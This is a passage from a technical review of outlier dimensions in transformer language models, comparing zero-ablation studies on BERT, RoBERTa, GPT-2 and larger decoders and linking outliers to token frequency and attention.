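Every query, key, value and MLP neuron receives exactly the same input as before the rotation. Each block writes a rotated version of its old update, and the final predictions are unchanged. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this in *SliceGPT* and use it to compress models.

In the invented model with 4,000 dimensions, a random rotation spreads the value of 1,000 over all coordinates, with a typical size of about 1,000/√4,000, or 15.8, in each. The largest coordinate is then typically around 60, so none meets Sun and colleagues' definition of a massive activation any more. Zeroing any one coordinate now changes little. But the vector still has a component of 1,000 along the direction into which *R* turned the old axis, and removing that component ruins the model just as zeroing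 the original coordinate did. So even if a model depends on a direction, that direction's alignment with a coordinate may be an artifact.

Elhage and colleagues applied this rotation in 2023 to a model with 200 million parameters and a modified RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. The loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, rose on average by much less than the difference between training runs with different random seeds. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, and their residual streams had almost no excess of extreme coordinate values. They concluded that alignment with the coordinates is probably a side effect of training. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same invariance to rotate away outliers before compressing a model to 4 bits.

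### How far the argument holds for LayerNorm

Rotating a vector before LayerNorm and rotating it back afterward can change the result, because subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. For example, with gains of 1 and biases of 0, LayerNorm turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). Rotating (3, 1) by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 2.83), which LayerNorm turns into (−1, 1), and rotating back gives about (0, 1.41). *KroQuant* (2026) reports a largest error of 0.92 for LayerNorm and 0.0000017 for RMSNorm in a numerical test with a random rotation.

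For a pre-LN model such as GPT-2 or Pythia, a rewrite removes the obstacle. With a gain-free RMSNorm, LayerNorm is

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(Mx) + b, \qquad M = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where *M* subtracts the mean, *I* is the identity matrix and **1** is a vector of ones. The stream is a sum, so one can subtract the mean from the embedding and from every update before adding them. This builds *M* into the embeddings and the output matrices, as Ashkboos and colleagues describe. The gains and biases go into the matrices and biases that come next. What remains is a model with plain RMSNorm and the same output, and one can rotate it freely.

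This rewrite does not work for BERT. In a post-LN model, the gain and bias act on the residual stream itself, and the result passes directly into the next addition as well as into the next block. The direct path has no matrix to absorb the gains, so rotating BERT without changing its output would generally require adding one, which would change the architecture. Individual coordinates therefore have a role in BERT that they lack in a rewritten GPT-2. For example, when layer 11 applies its small gain to dimension 381, it shrinks that coordinate of the stream, and the next layer receives the shrunken value.

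## Removing outlier dimensions from BERT and GPT models

Before 2021, several studies had found that BERT and related models tolerate pruning, the deletion of weights, of up to 30 or 40%. Kovaleva and colleagues then set to zero 48 of the 110 million weights in BERT-base, all of them belonging to its two outlier dimensions, and the model became far worse at filling in missing words. Because this experiment and its successors are zero-ablations, they can't show whether a model needs the information in a dimension or needs the dimension's values to be their usual size.

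### Zeroing one coordinate in every layer

Every BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm. If the gain and bias of dimension *j* are both zero, the output in that dimension is

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_j = 0\cdot\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+0 = 0$$

for every token. Kovaleva and colleagues made this change at the same index in all 12 layers of BERT-base, which takes 12 gains and 12 biases, or 24 numbers per dimension.

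That LayerNorm's other 767 outputs are unchanged, because it computes the mean and variance before it applies the gains. The damage starts in the next layer, where the attention block computes its queries, keys and values without the zeroed coordinate. Each layer also has another LayerNorm, between the attention block and the MLP, and its weights stayed intact. The coordinate can therefore become nonzero again before it reaches the MLP, but it returns to zero at the end of the layer.

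Kovaleva and colleagues measured loss on WikiText, using passages of up to 256 tokens with 15% of the tokens masked. As a control, they zeroed each of the other dimensions in turn and averaged the results. When they removed several outliers at once, the control was 1,000 random sets of the same number of ordinary dimensions.

| Model | Outliers | Intact | One random dimension | Most damaging outlier | Random set | All outliers |
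|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.87 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.22 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.95 | 3.21 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 2.03 | 5.23 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

These losses correspond to a perplexity of about 10 for the intact BERT-base, 28 without the worst outlier and 93 without both. In RoBERTa, the same removals raise perplexity from about 7 to 187 and then to roughly 2,600. Kovaleva and colleagues write that removing 24 numbers raises RoBERTa's loss by almost a factor of 4, but their table gives a factor of 2.6 for removing 24 numbers and 3.9 for removing 48.

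In a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*, RoBERTa correctly predicted the masked word in "comedy, [action], and horror", both when intact and after two random dimensions were removed. When its two outlier dimensions were removed instead, it predicted "dinner". It also changed unmasked words, which it only had to copy.

In BERT-base, zeroing dimension 308 adds about 1.03 to the loss, and zeroing dimension 381 adds only 0.14. Zeroing both adds 2.23, nearly twice the sum. Each dimension may partly compensate when the other is removed, or the network may tolerate a small disturbance but fail under a larger one. These explanations can't be distinguished from the losses alone.

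### Large weights elsewhere in the model

Random dimensions are a weak control for outliers, but Kovaleva and colleagues also tried a stricter one in BERT-base. They selected the largest gains or the largest biases from output LayerNorms across the network, and zeroed each one along with its corresponding bias or gain.

| Weights set to zero | Loss with 24 numbers | Loss with 48 numbers |
|---|---|---|
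| Random pairs of gain and bias | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| Largest gains and their biases | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Largest biases and their gains | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Dimension 308 | 3.32 | |
| Dimension 381 | 2.44 | |
| Dimensions 308 and 381 | | 4.53 |

They concluded that the damage comes from large weights that recur at the same index across layers, not from size alone. The result for the pair fits this conclusion, but the result for dimension 381 alone does not, because removing it does less harm than removing the largest gains or biases from scattered positions.

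The groups in this comparison also overlap. The same paper's appendix lists the weights by layer, and in eight of the 12 layers the largest bias belongs to dimension 308 or 381. The set of largest biases therefore very probably includes several weights from these outlier dimensions, which would explain part of its effect. A cleaner control would have excluded both dimensions first.

The BERT removals also don't show whether the model depends on a coordinate's variation or on its constant part, because Kovaleva and colleagues set both the gain and the bias to zero. Setting only the gain to zero would have removed the variation and left the coordinate fixed at its bias. In layer 11, where dimension 381 has a small gain and a large bias, most of what they removed was a constant.

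### Damage on language-understanding tasks

GLUE is a set of tasks that test how well models understand English. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on each task and then zeroed the outliers. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task. The table shows how many points the score fell on a 100-point scale. For CoLA and STS-B, the score is a correlation.

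| Task | 308, Kovaleva and colleagues | 381 | Both | 308, Puccetti and colleagues | 381 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2.2 | 13.7 | 27.9 | 3.1 | 11.3 | 26.1 |
| QQP (do two questions ask the same thing?) | 1.0 | 10.8 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 11.3 | 16.5 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 1.9 | 7.3 | 12.2 | 2.5 | 11.1 | 16.9 |
| SST-2 (is a film review favourable?) | 0.6 | 3.4 | 20.8 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 16.8 |
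| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 2.2 | 22.2 | 32.3 | 9.6 | 23.1 | 41.0 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 23.4 | 4.4 | 44.1 | 32.1 | 10.9 | 53.3 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 10.5 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 30.3 | 19.7 | 29.2 |
| RTE (like MNLI, with less data) | 7.2 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 10.5 | 11.0 |

In the replication, removing the outlier dimensions lowered average accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 84.5%. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33%, so the damaged model can still do part of the task.

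The two studies agree on which dimension matters more for every task except RTE. Dimension 381 matters more for MNLI, QQP, QNLI, SST-2 and CoLA, and dimension 308 matters more for STS-B and MRPC. The damage from removing both dimensions varies between fine-tuning runs. After the removal, MNLI accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.3 points across the five runs, compared with 0.2 for the intact model. For STS-B and MRPC, the deviation exceeds 15 points. All five runs start from the same pre-trained weights and reach nearly equal scores before the removal, so the damage depends partly on the details of fine-tuning.

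Removing the two dimensions together again does more harm than the separate removals combined. The effect is clearest on SST-2, where, in the original experiment, removing each dimension alone lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 3.4 points and removing both lowered it by 20.8. Accuracy may hide some of the damage from the single removals, because a prediction counts as correct as long as the right label still scores highest.

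Removing dimension 588 from RoBERTa lowers its accuracy much more than removing dimension 77. Puccetti and colleagues measured an MNLI accuracy of 87.6% for the intact model, 85.5% without dimension 77, 59.4% without dimension 588, and 44.9% without both. On QNLI, which has two possible answers, the model without both dimensions scored 50.6%, about the same as random guessing.

Kovaleva and colleagues pointed out that an attacker with access to a stored model could degrade it by changing a few dozen numbers. Because the model would still produce output, its operators might not notice the damage right away. The researchers recommended comparing model files with securely stored checksums.

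### Beyond text

Puccetti and colleagues looked for the same effect in a vision transformer from Google, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as BERT processes tokens. They chose dimensions 187 and 759 as its two candidate outliers, based on the size and position of their weights.

| Dimensions removed | Accuracy with 10 image classes (CIFAR10) | Accuracy with 100 image classes (CIFAR100) |
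|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 92.5 |
| 759 | 98.6 | 92.3 |
| 187 | 98.6 | 90.5 |
| Two random dimensions | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| 187 and 759 | 98.5 | 84.9 |

Removing the outliers together lowers the score by 7.6 points on the harder task and hardly at all on the easier one. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the model places 10 classes far enough apart that they stay separate without the outliers. If so, a test on an easy task can fail to show that a model depends on its outliers.

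They found no outliers in ESM, a transformer for protein sequences, or in Wav2Vec, a transformer for audio. They suspect this is because these models have small vocabularies, about 30 to 40 symbols compared with tens of thousands in a language model. But the models also differ from BERT in their data and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of vocabulary size.

### Which layers and weights matter

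Kovaleva and colleagues next zeroed the outliers of BERT-base in only some of its layers. Zeroing them in the first layer alone had little or no effect on the loss, and zeroing them in the last layer alone did not disrupt the model either. When they started from the last layer and added earlier ones, the loss rose step by step. The harm therefore builds up when the outliers are missing from many consecutive layers, and does not come mainly from the final conversion of a hidden state into words.

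The effect also depends on which kind of weight is removed. The same two indices stand out in other parts of BERT, such as the matrix through which the MLP writes to the residual stream. In preliminary tests, zeroing the corresponding weights in the embeddings or in these matrices made no significant difference, probably because a LayerNorm follows each of them and rescales and shifts the coordinate. If the MLP stops writing to dimension 308, the LayerNorm still applies its gain to the value already in the stream and adds its bias.

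Puccetti and colleagues zeroed one dimension in one layer at a time, which shows where each dimension has its largest effect. Removing dimension 381 harms MNLI accuracy and masked-word prediction most in layers 4 to 6. Removing dimension 308 raises the masked-word loss most around layers 10 and 11. The effect is smaller in layer 12, where no later layer processes the result.

This difference may explain why removing dimension 308 harms masked-word prediction more than removing 381 does, but harms most GLUE tasks less. Fine-tuning mainly changes the layers near the output, where dimension 308 matters most. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that these changes cancel part of the effect of removing 308, while the model still depends on 381 in the middle layers.

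RoBERTa has a similar division between its two outliers, but its most sensitive layers are 1 and 2, closer to the input than in BERT. Puccetti and colleagues suggest RoBERTa's longer pre-training as one possible reason.

### Fine-tuning after the removal

The drop in GLUE scores above comes from removing the dimensions after fine-tuning, when the other weights can no longer adapt. Kovaleva and colleagues also tried zeroing dimensions 308 and 381 in the pre-trained BERT-base before fine-tuning it on each task.

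| Task | Loss when the removal comes after fine-tuning | Loss when the removal comes before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 44.1 | 1.6 |
| CoLA | 32.3 | 2.9 |
| MNLI | 27.9 | 1.4 |
| SST-2 | 20.8 | 1.7 |
| QQP | 13.0 | 0.7 |
| QNLI | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| RTE | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| MRPC | 8.6 | 1.1 |

Fine-tuning a model after removing its outlier dimensions recovers nearly all of the lost performance. Scores remain slightly lower on every task, whereas removing ten random dimensions before fine-tuning raises or lowers scores by less than one point. With a single initialization per task, differences of about a point are hard to separate from ordinary variation between runs.

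The recovery shows that BERT can perform these tasks without the two coordinates, but it is weak evidence about what the coordinates encoded before. As Kovaleva and colleagues note, even a BERT with random weights learns many GLUE tasks fairly well through fine-tuning alone, so a good score after fine-tuning does not prove that the original computation is intact. A stricter test would continue pre-training after the removal and check whether the masked-word loss returned to 2.30.

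### When the dependence appears in training

To see when outliers form, Kovaleva and colleagues trained their own BERT-medium, with 8 layers and 512 dimensions, and saved it every 2,000 steps. The LayerNorm gains and biases began to move away from their starting values after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the training loss and the perplexity on new text started to fall. The researchers left open whether one change caused the other.

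Puccetti and colleagues pointed out that both changes coincide with the end of the learning-rate warm-up, so the warm-up schedule could have caused both.

They followed the effect over a longer period in a BERT-base model from MultiBERTs, a set of Google models trained with different random seeds and released with saved intermediate versions. Their chosen run had outliers at dimensions 218 and 674. They fine-tuned each saved version on MNLI and then removed the outliers. Removing dimension 218 started to cause clear damage after step 80,000, but removing 674 alone did not. The damage from removing 218 grew until about step 1,000,000, while the intact model improved to 83.5%.

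In the second million steps, the intact model gains only about one more point. The damage no longer grows steadily, but varies strongly between neighbouring checkpoints and slowly shrinks on average. Differences in the classifier's initial weights don't explain this variation, because it remains when every fine-tuning run starts from the same ones. All these results come from a single seed, but they show that a model's dependence on an outlier can keep changing long after the outlier has formed and after the model's test score has nearly stopped improving.

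### GPT-2 and larger decoders

Kovaleva and colleagues also removed dimensions from four models outside the BERT family. For these models, they chose the dimensions based on how much damage removing them caused, so some damage was guaranteed, but its size is still informative.

| Model | Task | Dimensions disabled | Intact loss | Loss after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | masked words | 2 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
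| XLNet | words in shuffled order | 2 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| BART | summarization | 2 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 large | next token | 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

GPT-2 seems much less affected than the other models by the removal of one dimension. Its loss rose from 3.0 to 3.2, which raises perplexity by only about a fifth. Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 is more robust because it is larger, with 770 million parameters. Disabling six dimensions, however, raised its perplexity more than 300-fold, equivalent to an increase of about 5.7 in the loss.

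The intervention was also different. GPT-2 is a pre-LN model, so its layers don't end with a LayerNorm that could set a coordinate to zero. Kovaleva and colleagues instead zeroed the row of each MLP's down-projection that writes to the chosen dimension, along with its bias. In a pre-LN model, coordinate *j* of the stream is a sum of three parts:

$$h_j = e_j + \sum_i A_{i,j} + \sum_i M_{i,j}$$

Here $e_j$ comes from the token and position embeddings, and $A_{i,j}$ and $M_{i,j}$ are what the attention block and MLP of layer *i* add. The intervention removes only the MLP part, so the coordinate keeps what the embeddings and attention blocks contribute, and its value need not be zero or even small. In BERT, by contrast, the coordinate is exactly zero at the end of every layer.

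For one dimension, the edit to GPT-2 also changes about 185,000 weights (0.024% of the model), compared with 24 in BERT-base. Comparing the two models by the number of weights changed is therefore misleading.

Some of the six dimensions are probably not outliers by other definitions. Dettmers and colleagues counted only two outlier dimensions in a GPT-2 of about the same size. Kovaleva and colleagues give no result for removing six random dimensions, so it isn't clear how much of the 300-fold increase depends on which dimensions are removed.

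Dettmers and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on decoders. They set the outlier dimensions to zero in the hidden states entering the attention blocks and compared this with zeroing seven random dimensions. They measured two effects:

- **Attention.** For each token, a head gives one token the largest share of its attention. This share averaged about 40% and fell to about 20% without the outliers. Removing random dimensions lowered it by at most 0.3%. The researchers measured each layer separately and passed the original attention weights on, so errors from earlier layers did not accumulate.
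- **Prediction.** Here they let the altered hidden states run through the whole network. Perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000% without the outliers, and by 0.1% without the random dimensions.

A 600 to 1,000% rise in perplexity makes it 7 to 11 times as high, which adds 1.9 to 2.4 to the loss. Dettmers and colleagues discuss this result in connection with models of 6.7 billion parameters or more. BERT-base is much smaller, but its loss rose by a similar amount, 2.23, when Kovaleva and colleagues removed its two outliers. Size is therefore a doubtful explanation for GPT-2's resistance to removal. The number of dimensions removed and the incomplete removal seem more likely to matter.

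The drop in attention suggests that removing the outliers damages the models partly by making their heads spread attention more evenly. It does not show how much of the increase in perplexity this change causes.

### Dominant dimensions with little effect on predictions

Timkey and van Schijndel found dimensions in the same families of models that are extremely large and yet seem to matter little. They selected dimensions by their share of cosine similarity. They then zeroed one dimension in one layer at a time, for the last four layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved:

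$$I(i,\ell) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(s)\,\big\Vert\,P(s \mid h^{\ell}_{i}=0)\big]$$

*P*(*s*) is the model's original probability distribution for input *s*, and the second distribution comes from the same model with dimension *i* set to zero in layer ℓ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. Unlike the loss, it also reflects changes that leave the probability of the correct word the same. They averaged the divergence over 10,000 predictions.

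Across the models, removing a dimension that dominated similarity often changed the predictions more than removing an ordinary one. But ranking the dimensions by their contribution to similarity gave a different order from ranking them by their influence on predictions. This mismatch was smaller in BERT than in GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions had almost no influence in the final layers.

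Timkey and van Schijndel report each dimension's influence as a share of the total over all 768 dimensions. A small share means other dimensions matter more, but it doesn't give the absolute size of the change, so one can't put these results on the same scale as the losses above.

In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) found tasks on which removing outlier dimensions does no harm or even helps. They set these dimensions to zero in hidden states from BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, which they call clipping, and averaged the vectors of each sentence. They then trained a linear classifier on the averaged vectors for three tasks, keeping the language model frozen. The table gives the best accuracy across layers.

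| Task | BERT | BERT, clipped | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, 2 classes) | 85.9 | 85.4 | 88.4 | 88.7 |
| IMDB (film reviews, 2 classes) | 86.8 | 86.4 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, 5 classes) | 46.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 47.0 |

No score changes by more than half a point. However, all three tasks concern the sentiment of film reviews, so they test only a narrow part of what the hidden states contain.

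Clipping improved results on tasks that compare vectors directly. In one task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Luo and colleagues answered yes when the cosine similarity of the word's two vectors exceeded a threshold. Clipping raised the best accuracy from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa. They also compared sentence vectors with human ratings of similarity on seven datasets. The best correlation rose for both models on every dataset, including from 58.6 to 63.1 for BERT on STS-B. These gains fit the finding that a few large coordinates can dominate the cosine.

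### Does the place of removal explain the conflict?

The studies differ in where they removed a dimension and in what processed the altered vectors afterwards.

| Study | Where the values become zero | What processes the result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues, BERT-base | end of all 12 layers | the original network | loss rises from 2.30 to 4.53 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues, BERT-base | end of the last layer only | the original output head | little change |
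| Dettmers and colleagues, decoders | input of the attention blocks | the original network | perplexity 7 to 11 times as high |
| Timkey and van Schijndel, GPT-2 and XLNet | one of the last four layers | the remaining layers, if any | hardly any change for dominant dimensions |
| Luo and colleagues, BERT and RoBERTa | vectors taken out of the model | a new linear classifier | accuracy within half a point |

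The closest comparison is on RoBERTa, where Luo and colleagues clipped dimensions 77 and 588, Puccetti and colleagues zeroed the same two, and both teams used SST-2. Zeroing the two dimensions in every layer of the fine-tuned model reduced accuracy from 95.0% to 68.8%, while clipping them from the extracted vectors left accuracy at about 88%. The choice of dimensions and task can't explain this difference.

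Luo and colleagues trained their classifier on the clipped vectors, so it never came to depend on the missing values. They also ran no further transformer layers on those vectors. Their best SST-2 result for RoBERTa comes from layer 8, both before and after clipping. A classifier can therefore detect a review's sentiment at that layer without the two dimensions, but the four layers that normally follow might still need them to work properly.

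Kovaleva and colleagues removed outlier dimensions from the last layer without retraining the output head, and the loss barely changed. So, at least in BERT-base, the absence of later layers is enough to make the removal nearly harmless.

The comparison is less direct for BERT because the two teams worked on different dimensions. Luo and colleagues clipped dimension 557, which has the smallest value in 96.6% of their BERT-base vectors, while Kovaleva and colleagues identified dimensions 308 and 381. The teams may have used different released versions of the model, or they may have found different dimensions in the same version because their criteria differed.

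Where a dimension is removed doesn't fully explain Timkey and van Schijndel's results, because they tested layers 9 to 11, which have other layers after them, as well as the last layer. Removal from late layers can also do harm, since dimension 308 in BERT-base has its largest effect on masked-word prediction around layers 10 and 11. Part of the explanation may be that they altered one layer at a time, by zeroing a LayerNorm's gain and bias for that dimension. In a pre-LN model such as GPT-2, this removes the dimension from the input to the block that follows the LayerNorm, but the value stays in the residual stream, where later blocks can still use it.

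At the very end of the network, a large coordinate can be harmless for a simpler reason. It adds $y_jU_{jv}$ to the logit of vocabulary token *v*. If the weights $U_{jv}$ are nearly the same for all tokens, the coordinate raises or lowers every logit by about the same amount. The softmax cancels such a shift:

$$\frac{e^{z_v+c}}{\sum_w e^{z_w+c}} = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

The coordinate could then dominate cosine similarity without changing a single prediction. Timkey and van Schijndel did not test whether this happens in GPT-2.

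The results for XLNet are the hardest to reconcile. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled two dimensions in all its layers, and the loss rose from 5.2 to 8.4. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed its dominant dimension in one late layer, and almost nothing changed. The two studies may not have removed the same dimensions, because the first chose them by the damage they caused and the second by their contribution to similarity between representations. Zeroing the same dimensions first in one layer and then in all of them would show whether the number of layers explains the difference.

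The experiments compared here date from 2020 to 2022, and their numbers apply to models of that period. Later work used newer open decoders but different interventions. Sun and colleagues zeroed single values in LLaMA2, while Macocco and colleagues removed whole dimensions from the last layer of eight decoders. They found that the outlier dimensions in that layer were linked to frequent tokens.

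## Token frequency in outlier dimensions

A few tokens make up a large share of English text. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) counted the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages, using GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Only 30 of these tokens account for a third of occurrences, another 1,215 for the next third, and the remaining 49,059 for the last third. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the ten most common tokens alone make up 23 to 25% of English Wikipedia.

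A model can profit from this imbalance without using any context. If it had to make the same prediction everywhere, it would reach the lowest loss by giving each token *v* a probability equal to its frequency $f_v$. This is the unigram distribution, and the matching logits are

$$z_v = \ln f_v + c$$

with the same constant *c* for all tokens. A token that is 1,000 times as common as another then has a logit 6.9 higher.

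Outlier dimensions could be related to input frequency or output frequency. When a decoder has read "the United" and predicts "States", the input frequency is how common "United" is, and the output frequency is how common "States" is. A dimension that tracks input frequency gives later layers information about the text, whereas one that raises the logits of common tokens affects the prediction directly, and can do so even if its value is the same for every text.

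### Input frequency in BERT

Puccetti and colleagues ran BERT-base on the validation part of WikiText-2 and recorded the values of dimensions 308 and 381 for each token at each layer. They then correlated these values with the token's frequency in Wikipedia and BookCorpus, which approximate BERT's training data. In both dimensions the correlation was much higher than in random ones, with a peak of about 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 means that a linear function of frequency accounts for a quarter of the variation in the value. The researchers describe a correlation with frequency itself, not its logarithm, so a few very common tokens probably influence the result strongly.

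The correlation changes from layer to layer, and differently for the two dimensions:

| Dimension | Correlation with input frequency | Layers where removal most harms masked-word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 381 | near zero in the first and last layers, highest in layers 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| 308 | high in the early layers, low in the final ones | 10 and 11 |

Removing dimension 381 does the most harm in the layers where it correlates most strongly with token frequency, as one would expect if later layers used the frequency information. Dimension 308 tracks frequency best in the early layers, where removing it does little harm, so losing frequency information can't be the main reason that removing it does damage in layers 10 and 11. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 behaves roughly like 381 and dimension 77 like 308.

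BERT adds a special token at the start of each input and a separator token at the end. These tokens are extremely common and could also carry information about position. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the analysis without them and found the same overall trends. After they fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, the pattern across layers stayed similar, but the highest correlation fell from 0.5 to 0.3.

These correlations show that the dimensions carry some information about the input token's frequency, or about something correlated with it. Common tokens are mostly punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of", so a dimension that separates function words from nouns would also correlate with frequency. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such covariates. The correlations also don't show that BERT uses this information. Testing that would require an experiment that changes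 the dimensions' values.

### From frequency to attention

One way these values could affect the rest of the network is through attention. In many of BERT's attention heads, nearly all tokens attend to the same few common tokens, such as the separator or a period, which appear as vertical bars in a plot of the attention weights. When Puccetti and colleagues removed both outlier dimensions, the bars disappeared from the heads of layer 10 in an example from MNLI.

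To test whether this holds more widely, they computed how much attention each token receives on average. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* in a passage of *n* tokens, the average for token *j* is

$$a_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{ij}$$

They calculated this attention measure for 1,500 WikiText sequences and, for each head, correlated it with the token's value in each outlier dimension. For random dimensions, the correlation was about zero. For dimension 308, it was high from the second layer on and decreased toward the end of the network. For dimension 381, it grew around layers 4 and 5 and disappeared in the last layer. Both patterns resembled those for the correlation with input frequency. In some of the first and last layers, the correlation with attention was negative, which the researchers had not expected.

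Puccetti and colleagues hypothesize that removing the outliers harms BERT because its attention heads can no longer focus on the special tokens. Dettmers and colleagues found that removing outlier dimensions flattened attention in decoders, which fits this hypothesis, but neither group restored the attention pattern to see whether performance recovered.

### Training BERT on altered frequencies

If skewed token frequencies cause outliers, training on less skewed text should weaken them. Puccetti and colleagues trained three BERT-medium models from the same initial weights, for 327,500 steps each, and changed only how they prepared the text:

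- The "sentence" model received a separator token after every sentence.
- The "chunk" model received one separator per sequence of 256 tokens, which made separators about ten times rarer.
- The "altered-frequency" model also had a separator after every sentence, but the researchers replaced about half of the occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones. They counted a token as common if it made up more than 0.001% of the corpus.

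They fine-tuned each model on MNLI and removed its outlier dimensions one at a time.

| Model | Intact accuracy | Dimension removed | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 79.6 | 378 | 66.9 |
| Sentence | 79.6 | 281 | 78.8 |
| Chunk | 79.2 | 378 | 47.4 |
| Altered-frequency | 76.8 | 362 | 74.4 |
| Altered-frequency | 76.8 | 353 | 75.8 |

In the altered-frequency model, a single removal lowers performance by at most 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 in the sentence model and 31.8 in the chunk model. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that the distribution of token frequencies in the training text contributes to the outlier phenomenon.

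They also point out that replacing so many common words damages the grammar of the text and makes the resulting model worse, even with its outlier dimensions intact. Its weaker dependence on outliers could partly result from that lower quality. A better control would do similar damage to the grammar without changing the frequencies, for example by replacing common tokens with other common tokens.

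The chunk model is hard to explain by separator frequency alone. Separators were ten times rarer in its training text, yet its outlier became far more important. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with only one strong outlier depends on it more. Each condition had only one training run, so the difference could also be due to chance.

### Output frequency in eight decoders

Macocco and colleagues studied output frequency by having their eight decoders predict the next token after each of the 50,000 WikiText contexts. They then set the last-layer outlier dimensions (those with extreme median values) to zero. In a separate test, they kept these dimensions and set all others to zero.

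The last-layer values were multiplied directly by the unembedding matrix to get the logits, so the final normalization had already been applied. Zeroing a dimension at this point removes its terms from the logits and leaves the other dimensions unchanged. The result is easier to interpret than that of zeroing a dimension at an earlier layer, because no later layer can fail from receiving input unlike what it was trained on.

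| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, intact (%) | Outliers removed (%) | Only outliers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-8b | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| OLMo-2-13b | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| OPT-13b | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |
| StableLM-12b | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

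Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. So in six of the models, at most a few dozen dimensions matter far more than their number suggests. But these models still work without them. Pythia-12b keeps about four fifths of its accuracy, whereas BERT and RoBERTa can collapse when their outliers are removed from every layer.

The predictions also become more varied. The number of different tokens the model predicts at least once rises from 7,504 to 11,116 in Pythia-12b and from 8,317 to 13,320 in OLMo-2-13b. StableLM-12b is the exception: its number falls from 8,029 to 1,821. Removing random dimensions does not make the predictions more varied.

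With only the outlier dimensions left, Pythia-12b predicts 195 different tokens over all 50,000 contexts. With 36 random dimensions it predicts about 7,250, almost always wrongly. The most frequent predictions from the outliers alone are mostly very common tokens:

| Model | Most frequent predictions with only the outliers kept |
|---|---|
| Pythia-12b | "the" (15,272), "a" (5,015), "D" (1,716) |
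| OLMo-2-13b | "the" (21,532), a space (11,275), a comma (3,515) |
| Llama-3-8b | "in" (15,172), a comma (10,063), an opening parenthesis (9,293) |
| Qwen-14b | a space (11,967), "the" (5,982), a comma (4,708) |
| Mistral-7b | "the" (1,665), "a" (1,619), a space (1,568) |
| OPT-13b | "I" (46,181) |
| Gemma-9b | a space (1,762) |

"The" and "a" together are the correct answer in 7.5% of the contexts, so a model that does little more than guess common words can still reach an accuracy of several percent.

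Macocco and colleagues also compared how often a model predicts each token with how often the token occurs in WikiText. They fitted a straight line to these counts on logarithmic scales, with one point per token. A slope of 1 means that predictions are proportional to frequency. In the intact Pythia-12b the slope is 1.35, so if one token is ten times as common as another, the model predicts it about 22 times as often. Without the outlier dimensions the slope is 0.74, and the model predicts the more common token about 5.5 times as often. The slope also fell in the other models except StableLM-12b, where it rose from 1.27 to 1.72. The decrease was slight in OPT-13b (from 1.34 to 1.25) and Gemma-9b (from 1.30 to 1.26).

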